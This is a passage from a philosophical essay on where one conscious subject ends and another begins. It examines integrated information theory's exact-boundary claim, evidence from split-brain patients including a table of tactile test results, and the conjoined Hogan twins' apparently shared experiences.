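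Defenders of IIT accept this consequence because they hold that every experience is definite. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* concludes that the physical basis of an experience must therefore be "a definite set of units, neither less nor more". The neuroscientist Christof Koch even presents the jump as a prediction. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), he writes that as a surgeon cuts through the fibres connecting the hemispheres, severing a few of them will at some point turn one mind into two.

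This answers part of the objection. The boundary falls wherever two quantities are equal, so it isn't arbitrary in the way that a limit of ten bits is. Gradual change can also produce a clear result in an election, where votes change one at a time but a one-vote lead wins the whole seat, because a law gives the seat to whoever has the most votes. IIT needs an equivalent law for consciousness. The definiteness of experience is not a strong argument for one, since someone can be sure of having a definite experience without knowing whether other parts of the same brain are having another. One can also reject the axiom, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson do when they allow that experiences may be only partly unified.

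Sendall (2026), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, describes another kind of exact limit, based on delay. Some theories require the parts of a subject to exchange signals within a certain time. If the longest round trip between any two parts is Λ and the time allowed is τ, the parts can belong to one subject only if

Λ ≤ τ

Suppose τ is 200 milliseconds and engineers slow down the cables between two halves of a machine. The halves could still be one subject at 199 milliseconds but not at 201, even though no cable has been cut. Sendall presents this as a constraint on what such theories can consistently claim, without endorsing any of them. The boundary is only as exact as τ, so if a theory says that signals must return within *about* a fifth of a second, the moment when the subject divides is vague too.

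### Patients with divided brains

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to relieve severe epilepsy. This is the closest case we have of dividing a conscious system in two, although smaller connections remain. In the standard account, the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, no longer has access to what the right hemisphere sees or feels. A patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right says "dog" and may draw a fire with the left hand, but does not report seeing the phrase "hot dog".

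*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with a fourth, called BT, who had kept about a centimetre of it at the back. Five bedside tests of vision, touch, spatial ability and language each compared tasks that one hemisphere could do alone with tasks that needed both. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the corresponding place on the other.

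| Patient | Callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm intact | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Guessing would have been right 20% to 25% of the time. The other tests gave similar but less consistent results. BT correctly reported how many fingers he saw in all four trials on each side, and named four of the five objects placed in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues had expected him to pass only the visual tests, because the part of the callosum he kept mainly connects visual areas. NR, whose callosum was fully cut, still copied all the block patterns with either hand. His family reported that he had regularly done similar tasks in rehabilitation, which may explain his success.

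Brain scans agree with BT's results. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with a partly cut callosum, even when only a centimetre was left. After a complete cut, the coordination broke down across much of the brain.

Koch takes these findings to support IIT. He thinks patients with a complete cut have two minds and BT has one, because BT's remaining fibres connect the areas at the back of the cortex that the theory regards as the basis of everyday experience. But the findings fit many other theories equally well. If unity depends on sharing information, two well-connected hemispheres should produce one subject, and two poorly connected ones should produce something closer to two. Nobody can calculate φₛ for a human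 brain, so IIT did not predict that one centimetre of fibres would be enough to preserve a single mind. A stricter test would compare BT with someone who had kept an equally small strip at the front of the callosum. Koch's account suggests that this patient's mind would be more likely to divide.

Bekir and colleagues suggest a threshold effect. An earlier patient, JKN, who may have kept less of the same region than BT, had problems with some tasks and not others. This is a threshold for reorganizing the brain to carry out certain tasks, and it resembles the Phase Transition View more than a jump at one fibre. If anything, JKN's mixed results suggest an intermediate stage. Koch's prediction concerns the moment when the scalpel passes through a few fibres, but the first tests of BT took place almost six years after his surgery. His brain may have had two poorly connected hemispheres for months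 before it learned to use the remaining fibres. Bekir and colleagues had no earlier tests to check this, only one patient like BT, and very few trials for some tasks.

### What a failed comparison shows

TJ's responses are the most striking evidence for two subjects. She insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand when it held an object. Yet when someone touched that hand, she could point to the spot with her left thumb. A natural interpretation is that one subject felt the touch and another spoke.

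However, the tests measure which information can guide which response. Bekir and colleagues define functional unity as the absence of these failures, so the term describes perception and behaviour. One subject might feel both hands but be unable to describe one of the feelings, because the brain's speech areas have no access to it. Two subjects who exchanged information quickly enough could pass every test that BT passed. Schwitzgebel and Nelson make the same point about their robots, which would answer questions almost identically just before and just after a jump from 201 subjects to one.

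Evidence from other patients also complicates the standard account. At the same symposium as Koch, Edward de Haan reported on two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. As the standard account predicts, they could not compare things on the left of their vision with things on the right. But they could report what something was and where it was anywhere in the visual field, in words or with either hand, including when they were very confident of having seen it. De Haan concludes that the surgery divides perception but does not necessarily produce two conscious agents.

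The results are hard to interpret whether we count one subject or two. If one subject saw both sides, we would expect it to be able to compare them. If there were two subjects, we would expect the one who speaks to know nothing about the left side. Bekir and colleagues prefer to explain similar earlier findings by cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere gives the other a hint through the body, such as a small movement. Michael Miller, one of Bekir's co-authors, told the symposium that some of the new patients had done a computerized version of one of those earlier experiments with eye tracking, and had shown no sign of unified control.

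Some philosophers, including Michael Lockwood and Elizabeth Schechter, have explored the possibility that a split-brain patient's consciousness is partly unified. An emotion that depends on structures beneath the cortex might be unified with the visual experience in each hemisphere, while the two visual experiences are not unified with each other. This would explain why patients fail some tests yet seem undivided in ordinary life. But patients would behave the same way if each hemisphere had its own copy of the emotion, in which case there would be two ordinary subjects who felt alike.

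Brain scans don't remove the difficulty. Another Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract describes eight patients, six with a complete cut, who were scanned at rest and while watching a film. The researchers had noticed that some areas for sensation and movement still seemed to work together after a complete cut, even in patients who failed the behavioural tests. They wanted to know whether hemispheres with no direct link could appear connected simply because they received the same input. Bostrom's divided computer shows that this is possible in principle, since its halves match perfectly after the last link is gone. Coordinated activity is therefore evidence of unity only if one side's activity depends on the other's.

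### The Hogan twins

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are twins joined at the head. A band of tissue connects their thalami, which relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Their case resembles Roelofs's series stopped after the first few connections. *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane 2020) collects what was then known about them from documentaries and newspapers, since nobody had yet published a thorough scientific study.

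When her own eyes are covered, Tatiana can report what both of Krista's eyes see, and Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Each can feel where someone touches the other, and Krista tastes food in Tatiana's mouth, including ketchup, which Tatiana likes and Krista dislikes. During one headache they cried out at the same moment, and Tatiana later said they both had it. After a fall from a sledge, however, Krista said she had felt the blow to Tatiana's body but it hadn't hurt her.

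Cochrane thinks it very unlikely that the twins are a single subject. They have different preferences, sometimes fight, and each seems to control some limbs that the other can't. It is harder to tell whether two subjects share one token of an experience, such as the pain in Krista's arm, or each have their own. There could be two pains if the signal branched before it became conscious, or if Krista's pain caused a copy in Tatiana.

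We couldn't settle this from the twins' reports, because even perfectly matching descriptions might come from two separate experiences that are exactly alike. Different reactions wouldn't settle it either, since the twins could share a taste that only one of them liked. Similarly, two people could share the sound of the note D while one heard it with F sharp, as part of a major chord, and the other with F natural, as part of a minor one.

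Cochrane therefore argues from brain research, which has found no single place where everything becomes conscious, so he thinks each part of an experience is located where the brain processes it. When Krista's arm hurts, her thalamus processes some of the pain before anything reaches Tatiana. If that part of the pain is conscious for both twins, it is in the same place for both, and making a second copy elsewhere would be wasteful. He concludes that they probably share at least some of their pain.

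On some theories, nothing in the thalamus is conscious until it interacts with much larger parts of the brain, and the twins don't share those parts. Cochrane replies that the processes that make a pain conscious need not be where the pain is. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many pains there are. If Krista's thalamus contributes to one conscious process in her brain and another in Tatiana's, two experiences might depend on the same tissue, just as two conversations can run on one processor.

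Cochrane also proposes a test in which someone tries to change the quality of one twin's pain without changing the other's. This is possible in principle, but it would require far finer control over the brain than anyone now has. Success would show that there were two pains. Cochrane thinks failure would show that there was only one, but the test would also fail if two pains depended on the same neurons, because any change to those neurons would alter both.
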